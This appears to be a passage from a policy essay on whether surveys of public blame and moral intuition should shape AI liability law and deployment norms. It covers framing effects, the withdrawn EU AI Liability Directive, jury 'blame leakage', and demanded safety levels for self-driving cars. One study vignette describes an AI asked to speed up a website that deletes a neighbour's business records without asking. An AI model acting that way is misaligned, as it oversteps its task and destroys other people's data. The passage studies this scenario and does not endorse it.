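In a large sample, the majority is right when the wording is fair and wrong when it is misleading, so extra respondents can't raise its accuracy above 70%, the chance that the wording is fair. The size of the majority does little to show which kind of wording was used, because fair wording would produce a majority of about 61% for the right answer and misleading wording a majority of about 59% for the wrong one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more general theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

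Using more wordings helps. Suppose five teams each write their own version of the vignette, each version has an independent 30% chance of being misleading, and each team surveys 1,001 people. If the researchers accept whichever answer wins in at least three of the five surveys, they will be right about 84% of the time. A single survey of 5,005 people with one wording would still be right only 70% of the time. This method applies Condorcet's theorem to wordings instead of people, and it again depends on errors being independent. Five versions that all leave out the carmaker's advertising share an error, and new wording won't remove a prejudice that respondents already hold.

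Averaging blame ratings does not remove an error that respondents share. At a cattle fair in 1906, the English scientist Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of an ox's slaughtered weight, and the median guess was within 0.8% of the true figure. If everyone had guessed 100 pounds too high, the median would have been too high as well. Galton could have detected that error by comparing the guesses with the actual weight, but survey researchers have no equivalent measurement of how much blame someone deserves.

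### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) uses the effects of wording and order to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. If a morally irrelevant change reverses someone's judgment of a case, one of the two judgments must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. He argues that such effects occur in many circumstances, that moral judgments made in those circumstances are unreliable, and that people ought to know this. He concludes that people aren't justified in holding those judgments without independent confirmation. The judgments may still be true, but a regulator who accepts this argument would need some other reason to believe a majority before treating its view as evidence.

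The underlying research on framing effects is hard to dismiss. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), the experimental philosopher Knobe contrasts it with research on "priming", in which subtle cues supposedly change people's judgments. He writes that priming studies have failed spectacularly to replicate, while framing effects still look solid.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable judgments need support but asks how often framing changes people's answers. In one experiment, people read two versions of a story in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Nick and Kathy are strangers in one version and friends in the other. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those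 who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point gap that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects, that share averaged 80%. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had used as an example of too much unreliability. Most of the studies also used strange dilemmas, so people's firm convictions about ordinary cases may be steadier.

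In the meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups isn't the probability that a given person's answer depends on the frame. In the car example, suppose 34% of people would rate lying to a friend as worse only in the first order, and 12% only in the second. The two groups would still differ by 22 points, but 46% of people would give answers that depend on the order. The published percentages are compatible with any figure from 22% to 46%, and the top of that range is just above the figure in Sinnott-Armstrong's example.

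Researchers have to show the same people both frames to narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments. This design has its own weakness, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

Even if Demaree-Cotton is right that framing changes 20% of answers, the other 80% aren't necessarily correct. Someone whose answer depends on the frame is wrong under one of the two frames, so framing alone implies an error rate of at least 10%, averaged over both. The true rate could be much higher, because a person who gives the same answer under both frames may be wrong both times. McDonald and colleagues point out that psychologists can show a way of forming moral judgments to be unreliable, but not reliable. Demaree-Cotton's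 figure is therefore a good reply to a sweeping dismissal of moral intuitions, but it doesn't give a regulator a positive reason to trust a majority.

People can improve their own answers to some extent. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases, and 62% of the pairs received inconsistent answers at first. Any difference on a six-point scale counted as inconsistent, and the average gap was only about one point per pair. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% when participants judged the cases again one at a time, and by 38% when they saw each pair side by side.

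However, consistent answers can still be wrong, and seeing two cases together can reverse a judgment. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who judged cases separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. People who judged the two together ranked them the opposite way. We can't tell from these data which format produces the better answer.

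### Explaining a judgment away

A debunking argument explains a belief by a cause that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. If everyone in a village thinks it is noon because they all looked at the same stopped clock, their agreement is no evidence about the time. It may still be noon, but the villagers need another reason to think so. Similarly, agreement on an answer to a moral question is evidence for that answer only if people agree partly because it is correct.

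The trolley problem is the usual moral example. *Moral judgments and intuitions*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a study of thousands of people. The vast majority thought it permissible to divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of several, but wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

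Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested another explanation by asking 1,418 academics to rate how bad each act was from 1 to 7. On average, they rated diverting a runaway boxcar 3.7, pulling a lever to drop a person in front of it 4.5, and pushing a hiker in front of it 5.3. Dropping and pushing both use the victim as a means, so the most obvious reason for the 0.8-point difference between them is physical contact. That difference is half the gap between diverting and pushing. If physical contact is morally irrelevant, that half is no evidence for the philosophers' principle, although the other half may be.

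The Routledge entry also describes brain scans suggesting that areas associated with emotion are more active when people make judgments like the one against pushing. The scans alone do little to debunk those judgments, because people can feel anger or horror at things that really are wrong. A debunker also has to argue that the emotion is responding to something morally irrelevant, which is a moral claim that brain scans can't establish.

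How much agreement in a blame survey counts as evidence depends on why people agree. Suppose most respondents blame the driver of a partly automated car more than its software because the driver had agreed to watch the road. A court can check whether the driver did agree and whether that was reasonable to expect. But if respondents blame the driver only because it is easier to picture a person acting differently, their agreement is weak evidence of what the driver deserves. The two groups could give identical ratings, but researchers could try to tell them apart by varying what the driver had agreed to do.

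### Are philosophers better judges?

A regulator who distrusts the public's intuitions could ask philosophers instead. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes the usual argument for doing so. It holds that laypeople's susceptibility to wording is no more reason to doubt moral philosophers than laypeople's mistakes in mathematics or physics are to doubt experts in those fields. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this argument requires that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and be less subject to irrelevant influences.

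The evidence so far mostly goes against the idea that philosophers resist order effects better than other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected philosophers and non-philosophers to a similar degree. Their later study included 497 philosophers. To make the effect easier to resist, they had half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case. That half took about twice as long as the others.

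Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers and other academics about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The researchers found no sign that reflection, familiarity with such cases or self-reported expertise reduced the effect.

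*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) provides weak evidence that framing affects philosophers' moral judgments less than laypeople's. In one scenario, participants were asked whether a man on a pier should divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers changed significantly depending on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, but philosophers' answers did not. The evidence is weak because, over all five scenarios, the groups did not differ significantly in how much the framing affected them. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict without experiments which biases philosophers will resist.

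There is therefore little reason to trust an ethics commission's gut reactions much more than the public's. Simana (2023) warns in *Malleable Morality* that governments commonly assume experts reach their moral judgments by deliberate reasoning, when those judgments may mainly be intuitions that respond to the social setting. But experts can also supply arguments, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on tests of reasoning. People who don't share an expert's intuition can still check the expert's argument, so the argument is a better candidate than the intuition for the independent support that Sinnott-Armstrong demands.

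### A claim to be heard

People can have a claim to influence a rule even if they are poor judges of right and wrong. Condorcet's theorem is about whether a group reaches the correct answer, but many democratic theorists also care about whether the procedure is fair to the people who will live under the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some of them think it is unfair to exclude even someone who is incompetent beyond reasonable doubt from a democratic decision, because citizens have a right to an equal opportunity for influence. The philosopher David Estlund, who rejects Condorcet's assumption about competence, argues more narrowly that even if some people are wiser than others, no one can identify them with enough certainty to justify their rule to everyone else. The experiments on philosophers support Estlund's view, at least for judgments about short cases.

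Suppose a city is deciding how much room self-driving cars must leave when passing cyclists. More room makes cycling safer but slows traffic. A cyclist's view should count because she will bear the risk, and a bus passenger's because he will bear the delay. Neither has to show any talent for ethics. Cyclists' views also don't have to be independent. If most cyclists want more room because they have all been frightened on the same road, each still has a claim to be heard.

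A survey that serves this purpose still needs informed answers from the people who will live under the rule, and even a million volunteers from other countries could not replace them. It also still needs varied wording. Horvath made this point to a reader who doubted that intuitions are evidence of moral truth, noting that biases can also keep people from recognising their own commitments.

A survey only partly satisfies people's claim to be heard. The researchers choose the questions, respondents can't object to them, and most of the people affected never receive an invitation. The city could do better by publishing the results, letting others respond, and explaining its reasons if it decides against the majority. It would still not have to do what most people want.

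The claim also applies more clearly to rules than to verdicts about individuals. Hank's neighbours have a claim to influence the traffic laws they live under, but this does not entitle them to have Hank blamed just because most of them want it. Hank is entitled to a correct judgment about what he did, so anyone who uses a survey to decide what he deserves still has to show that the respondents are likely to be right.

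## Surveys and liability rules

Even if most people are wrong about what Hank deserves, a legislature might have a practical reason to write liability rules that match their view. People may be more willing to obey laws, and jurors more willing to apply them, when the results seem fair. Scholars have developed this argument mainly for criminal punishment, and only part of it applies to rules about who pays for harm caused by AI.

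### Empirical desert

In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that criminal law should punish people roughly as much as their community thinks they deserve. Robinson calls this standard empirical desert, because researchers discover it by surveying people instead of doing moral philosophy.

Most people obey the law even when no police are watching, partly because they think it is a reasonable guide to how they should behave. If courts often punish people who seem not to deserve it, or release people who seem to deserve it, the law loses some credibility. People then become less willing to report crimes, give evidence or follow rules whose purpose isn't obvious. A government that cares only about reducing crime therefore has a reason to respect popular ideas of justice, even if those ideas are mistaken.

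This works only if people broadly agree about what offenders deserve. Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. The rankings were almost identical, with an agreement score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is also some evidence that unfair laws make people less law-abiding. In experiments for *Flouting the Law* (2005), Janice Nadler found that people who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to break unrelated ones, such as traffic rules. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, shortly after reading a story that had probably annoyed them.

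Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein ran seven studies to test the theory for *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013). They confirmed that people rank crimes similarly, but found little agreement about how much punishment each crime deserves, which a sentencing law has to specify. Mock jurors similarly agree about how outrageous conduct is but not about how many dollars to award. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found that the link between unfair punishment and willingness to obey the law was complicated and not always in the expected direction.

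Another objection is that people may care more about fair treatment than about results. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and concluded that the law's legitimacy depends heavily on whether police and judges seem to follow fair procedures. If Tyler is right, a court that listened to both sides and explained its decisions could keep the public's respect while reaching results that a survey would not have predicted.

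### From punishment to compensation

The argument about obedience is weaker for tort law, which makes people compensate others for harm they have wrongfully caused. Many defendants in AI cases will be companies whose lawyers and insurers can estimate a rule's cost whether or not they think it is fair. Most people don't know whether their state applies joint and several liability, so they can hardly lose respect for the law because of it.

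Jurors are the main exception, because they may learn the rule and then try to avoid its effects. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue on American states where a victim who is more than half at fault gets nothing. Juries there are less likely to put the victim's share of fault above half than juries in states that only reduce the victim's compensation. The states may differ in other ways, but we would expect this difference if some jurors adjust their findings to avoid a result they consider unfair.

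Tort law also has to deter harm. Havu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, argues that AI systems will not be fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, so liability rules should give the people involved an incentive to reduce harm efficiently. The person the public blames most, such as an inattentive driver, isn't always the one best placed to prevent future accidents.

Liability also differs from criminal sentencing because it determines compensation. A shorter prison sentence usually takes no money from the victim, but assigning a company a smaller share of fault can leave an injured person with unpaid medical bills. A legislature that favours the company because survey respondents blame it less needs to be able to justify that choice to the injured person.

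Empirical desert gives legislators some reason to avoid liability rules that most jurors would find outrageous, but it is much less useful for choosing among the many rules that nobody would find outrageous.

### The European Commission's behavioural study

The clearest official use of a survey in this field had little to do with blame. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation under national laws that require them to prove fault. In an example from the Commission's impact assessment, a cleaning robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, hits it and injures the baby. The cause might be a flaw in the vision software, an update that nobody installed or an inattentive supervisor, and the family would struggle to find out which.

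The assessment proposed making companies disclose records about high-risk AI systems when a victim sued. If a company had broken certain safety rules, courts could also presume that the breach had caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

The Commission hired the research firms Kantar and Behavia and the think tank CEPS to study how liability rules affect consumers' attitudes. According to CEPS's *Behavioural Study on civil liability*, the purpose was to inform officials while they prepared the new rules. Mosoreanu, Ulicna and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural study on the link between challenges of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 8,079 adults in Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. They recruited at least 1,000 people in each country and used quotas and weights to match the population. They also interviewed 18 consumers in depth.

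In an experiment within the survey, each respondent saw a picture of an autonomous lawnmower, a robot that carries groceries or a smart irrigation system, and then read an invented news article about an accident it had caused. The researchers randomly assigned the product and whether the damage affected the owner or somebody else, which made six groups of about 1,350 people.

Everyone then read three invented newspaper interviews with a legal expert, in random order. Each interview described a different liability rule and the victim's chances of compensation. After each one, respondents answered questions about their attitudes to the product.

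When the damage was to their own property, respondents were less willing to buy the product if they would have to prove somebody else's fault, and more willing if the law eased that burden or made another party, such as the producer, strictly liable. When the product had harmed somebody else, respondents preferred rules under which they would probably not have to pay. But they were more willing to buy if the victim could easily get compensation from another party than if the victim simply could not prove fault, so they seem to have cared about victims as well as their own money.

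The European Commission's *Behavioural insights for artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the researchers assumed a lower chance of compensation under rules that put the burden of proof on the victim. The experiment therefore varied the rule and its expected results together, so the answers can't show which of the two mattered. This is tolerable in a study of demand, because buyers probably care mostly about their chances of being compensated. But the experiment provides no evidence that existing law leaves victims of AI without compensation, since respondents were told that it would.

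Annex 4 of the impact assessment, which summarises the study, gives the direction of each effect but not its size. With samples this large, even a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two of the six groups would be statistically significant, though it might hardly affect sales. The procedure could also have exaggerated the effects. Respondents compared three liability rules within minutes of reading about an accident, whereas someone shopping for a lawnmower may not think about liability at all.

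The European Commission used the survey to predict whether people would trust and use AI. It argued that people who expect no compensation trust AI less and are less willing to use it, so making claims easier would help companies as well as victims. It estimated that its preferred policy would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. This estimate assumed 5% growth in the part of the market that liability problems affected, a figure based on a separate economic study. The survey therefore supported the claim that the policy would benefit the market, but not the estimate of how much.

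The study was not meant to establish who deserved blame for the accidents. The Commission argued on moral grounds that people harmed by AI should be as well protected as people harmed by other technologies, and that argument did not depend on the study. Officials also didn't treat public support as decisive. In a separate public consultation, 68 of the 88 EU citizens who answered the question wanted the EU to harmonise strict liability fully. The Commission put off that decision, partly because the riskiest products were not yet on the market and would be hard to define in a law.

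### What became of the proposal

The European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), a second impact assessment, criticised the Commission for exploring too few policy options and cutting short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice followed on 6 October. The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement.

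IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) quotes another argument, from Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. The Commission had proposed the directive partly to reduce fragmentation, but the proposal would have let countries keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble. A forecast of consumer trust could do little to resolve a disagreement among politicians.

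Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* contrasts that proposal with the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed at the same time and the EU adopted. The revised directive applies to products released from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove fault. Companies liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable.

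It covers only part of what the abandoned proposal would have. The family in the cleaning-robot example could sue the robot's manufacturer, but a claim that the cleaning company had supervised the robot badly would still depend on national law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) recommends making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk AI system, for reasons of legal certainty, efficiency and harmonisation.

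Surveys might still have a small role under the revised directive, because whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. A court could use a survey to learn how safe people expect a cleaning robot to be, but not how safe they are entitled to expect it to be. If the two were the same, a company could escape liability by making products so unreliable that people stopped expecting them to be safe.

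### Blaming an AI system that cannot pay

In many American cases, the jury divides fault among the parties, so judgments about fault affect compensation more directly. An AI system can't be one of those parties because it isn't a legal person. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on where jurors put the blame they would otherwise give to the AI.

In one study, 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, learned a simplified legal test of fault. An act counted as fault only if it was careless, the harm was foreseeable, and the harm probably would not have happened without it. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss.

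In one case, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The chatbot company uses the upload as training data. Other users then extract long passages and post them online, and the publisher cancels the author's book deal. In another case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up a website, and the system deletes business records belonging to a neighbour who shares the server.

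Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants did so more often in the cases about the novel and the server (40% and 37%) than in two cases where the company's product had not caused the harm (16% and 10%).

The 36% is lower than in studies by Malle's group, where at least half of respondents were willing to blame a machine. The most likely reason is that these participants had just learned a legal definition of fault and had three other parties to choose from. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used themselves were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 for the perceived ability to feel pain and pleasure.

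Participants also disagreed about how separate an AI system is from its maker. In the server case, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking anyone, and thought the company deserved no separate blame because it wasn't directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

The researchers then told everyone that the AI could bear no fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given the same first answer in the case of the leaked novel, with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% in three different ways:

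| Second answer | Author | Company | Editor | Author's compensation | If the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The last two columns assume that the author's compensation falls as the author's share of fault rises, and that each defendant owes only its own share. In the second row, the participant in effect divided each remaining share by 0.85 so that they again added up to 100%. In the third row, the author's share rose from 10% to 25%, although the participant had learned nothing new about the author. The company's share fell from 40% to 30%, even though the AI was its product.

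Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. Their looser measure counts any noticeable increase for the victim or the user, so it includes the second row. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had given the AI some fault. Their stricter measure counts only increases beyond proportional rescaling, as in the third row. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The stricter measure excludes two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other shares to rescale.

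The 73% figure shows a problem only if the company should take over the AI's entire share. There are good arguments for that, but rescaling everyone's share is not obviously unfair to anyone. The 27% figure is better evidence, though it represents only 26 judgments, about 7% of those in the analysis. Some of those participants may also have reconsidered the case. The researchers reminded people of their earlier answers, so forgetting doesn't explain the changes, but no comparison group divided the fault again without hearing anything new about the AI.

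Where leakage occurs, it can weaken deterrence. Suppose the company could spend $5,000 on a safeguard that removes a 10% chance of the $100,000 loss. If it expects to bear 55% of the fault, its expected liability is $5,500 and the safeguard is worth buying. At 47%, its expected liability is $4,700, and at 30% it is $3,000. In both of these cases the company saves money by skipping the safeguard, although the safeguard would prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

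### Making one defendant pay for everything

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided between them. The author in the table could then collect the full $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the company, even if the editor had no money. Nevada and Oregon provide a precedent, since they normally make each careless defendant pay only its own share but have exceptions for harm from hazardous substances.

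The proposal would protect victims when blame leaks to a user who can't pay, but not when it leaks to the victims themselves. In the third row, the author would still lose $15,000 because the author's own share increased. By the looser measure, blame leaked only to the victim in 23 of the 97 judgments.

A common worry about such rules is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay for everything. To test this, the researchers had participants divide the fault a third time while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party would owe. Some participants had learned rules under which liability jumps at a certain percentage of fault, and others had learned rules without a jump. In the first group, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the second group, which had not heard of the thresholds, 3 of 131 judgments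 crossed them.

One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which the company could have to pay the editor's share as well. They justified this by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case description didn't say. None of the participants whose allocations crossed a threshold acknowledged its effect on compensation. If real jurors do the same, a judge reading their reasons would have trouble noticing.

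The researchers conclude that jurors are unlikely to abuse the proposed rule, but the evidence is limited. Joint and several liability increased findings of fault against the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect is possible. Participants also weren't told which defendants could afford to pay, whereas real jurors may guess that an AI company has more money than an editor.

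The researchers accept that their rule could be expensive for small AI companies. It could also hurt users, because either the company or the user can be made to pay the other's share. If the company went bankrupt, the author in the first row could demand the whole $90,000 from the editor, who was only 35% at fault.

Another remedy is to let jurors blame the AI and then add its share to the company's. American courts already treat employees this way. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%. The same method would give the company 55% in the case of the novel, regardless of how jurors would have reassigned the AI's share. It would protect the author as well as the editor, but courts would first have to let jurors assign fault to something that isn't a legal person.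 Nguyen and colleagues discuss the comparison with employees but don't commit to it.

### Following lay blame or correcting for it

These data could support opposite policies. A legislator who wants the law to follow lay blame could argue that a company should pay less when jurors put more of the fault on the user or the victim, while one who wants to correct for lay blame could use the same finding to justify making the company pay more. Awad and Levine took the second view when they suggested federal safety standards for cars that share control with a driver.

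Anyone who wants to correct for lay blame has to explain what is wrong with it, which the survey's averages alone can't show. The mistake is easier to identify when blame shifts to the victim. A participant who raises the author's share of blame after learning only that an AI has no legal personality does so for an irrelevant reason. Blaming the driver of a partly automated car is less clearly a mistake, because the driver may have agreed to watch the road.

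Even if respondents are right about what the driver deserves, a safety standard could be justified where the manufacturer can prevent similar crashes more cheaply than drivers can. The standard would add an incentive that blame doesn't provide.

The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to, because work by Lima and colleagues suggests that people don't expect payment to match blame exactly. In the EU study, people were more willing to buy a product if another party was strictly liable for damage to their property, though they answered as imagined owners, who would benefit from that rule. A legislature that wants to follow public opinion about compensation should therefore ask about compensation rather than infer the answer from people's views about blame.

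Researchers could do this by showing people a jury's division of fault and what each party would pay under several rules, then asking which result is fair. One version could describe a company that is 30% at fault and must also pay the share of a user who has no money. If most people accepted that, empirical desert and deterrence would support the same rule. If they found it outrageous, the legislature would have to weigh the victim's loss against the risk that jurors would set the company's share of fault at zero to spare it from paying the user's share.

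## Surveys and norms for deploying AI

A regulator who sets a deployment norm has to decide before any accident whether to allow the risk at all, whereas a jury divides fault afterward. Public opposition is one of the things the regulator has to consider, but people oppose the same machine for different reasons. Crash records may change the minds of people who think a driverless car will crash more often than they would, but may not matter to people who think no machine should decide who lives.

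### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk who should make life-changing decisions. In a typical study, about 240 people read about either a human or a machine, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. The average ratings included:

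| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The standardised effect sizes range from about 1.6 for driving and parole to 0.62 for the successful surgery. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than one of the machine about 87% of the time for driving or parole and 67% of the time for the successful surgery. The driving figure probably overstates the aversion, because half the respondents were in effect asked whether people should be allowed to drive cars.

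The surgery cases are more informative because the doctor and the computer make the same decision with the same result. The version where the child dies used loaded language, describing the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But when the researchers cut similar language from the missile case, the gap fell only from 1.28 points to 1.12.

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem unable to think or feel as humans do. Respondents who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker also found its role less acceptable, but that is only a correlation. When the researchers gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with slightly more feeling but were no more willing to let it decide.

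Two other changes worked better. One was to have the computer advise the doctor. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and four the computer. The other was to make the computer better at the job. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer over the doctor. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it.

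Preferring a doctor to an equally good machine harms no patient, so the 7% figure doesn't show that people are irrational about machines. Most respondents seem to have treated their preference for a human as a tie-breaker, which they gave up when keeping it would have meant more deaths. The other 28% still chose the doctor, even though that meant 20 more failures in every 100 cases.

A higher success rate mattered much less when people judged one decision-maker at a time. In that version, raising the rate to 95% had no detectable effect, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A regulator choosing between doctors and computers should give more weight to the side-by-side answers. The separate ratings may better predict how a patient will react to hearing that a computer made the decision.

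No other team appears to have repeated these experiments with the original materials, but related studies mostly agree with them. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that Gogoll and Uhl found people in the laboratory strongly averse to delegating tasks to an algorithm when the results affected somebody else. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, asked 793 Swiss students about AI deciding criminal cases. Both the consistent application of rules and the ability to understand people's feelings affected whether the students would permit it, so a court system that advertised only its consistency would not address their concern about understanding feelings.

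The advisory role may not be a complete solution either. Myers and Everett found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust advisors who give utilitarian advice, the kind they expect from a machine.

### How safe people want the cars to be

A self-driving car has to be safer than human drivers to save lives, but people may demand much more than that before they will ride in one. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans, 1,745 of whom gave usable answers. It asked some of them how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the others the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

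The researchers suspected that people overrate their own driving. If so, a self-driving car slightly better than the average driver would seem to them a step down from driving themselves. Respondents did rate themselves highly. Their median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves higher also demanded safer cars.

That answer isn't necessarily absurd, because a few bad drivers can raise the average a lot. Suppose nine drivers have one accident each over some period and a tenth has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are right to think they have half as many accidents as average. A car that was 10% safer than average would have 1.8 accidents, more than any of those nine drivers has. If all ten switched to such cars, the total would fall from 20 accidents to 18. If only the dangerous driver switched, it would fall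 to 10.8.

A second survey avoided this problem by asking people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven accident rates are, so many respondents must have been wrong.

It's less clear that overconfidence explains the high demands. In an experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them about the tendency to overrate one's own driving. On average, this group placed themselves at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd. They also became less demanding about human drivers, but not detectably less demanding about self-driving cars. The earlier correlation might partly reflect people who give high answers on every scale.

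Whatever the cause, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. This comparison is more trustworthy than the thresholds themselves, because both groups used the same scale. In the first survey, the scale ran from "equal to the average human driver" to "all accidents eliminated", so someone with no firm view who chose the middle would be counted as wanting half of all accidents eliminated.

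### The cost of waiting

A regulator who waits for safer cars leaves people to drive themselves in the meantime. The number of deaths this causes each year is roughly:

Deaths from waiting = D × s × r

Here D is the number of road deaths per year with only human drivers, s is the share of driving that automated cars would do, and r is the proportion by which they reduce deaths per mile.

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would do a tenth of the driving as soon as they were legal. They are 10% safer than human drivers in the first year, 20% safer in the second, and so on. Over eight years, the results would be:

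| Policy | Deaths prevented, years 1–4 | Deaths prevented, years 5–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them now | 4,000 | 10,400 | 14,400 |
| Wait until they are 50% safer | 0 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Wait until they are 90% safer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow them now, but a backlash halves their use | 2,000 | 5,200 | 7,200 |

Waiting for near-perfect cars leads to 14,400 additional deaths, most of them after the cars are already 50% safer. A regulator who doubts the early evidence can therefore accept some delay, but should be much more reluctant to hold back a car that is clearly more than 50% safer.

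Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that allowing cars that are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones. RAND also expected early use to provide data that would speed up improvement. The table leaves out that benefit, so it may understate the cost of waiting.

The last row shows how a public backlash could justify waiting. If early crashes frighten people so much that they use the cars half as often, allowing the cars now saves fewer lives than waiting until they are 50% safer. In this example, waiting becomes the better policy once a backlash cuts use by about 28%. This is a version of the ethical opt-out in which people refuse the cars because of safety. Surveys could help to predict such a backlash, though thresholds on a slider are a poor substitute for evidence of what people do after a crash.

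A regulator also doesn't have to wait to permit self-driving cars until they are safe enough that most people would ride in them. If 11% would use a slightly safer car, the other 89% can keep driving. But they will still share the road with it, so they have a legitimate interest in whether it is safe.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

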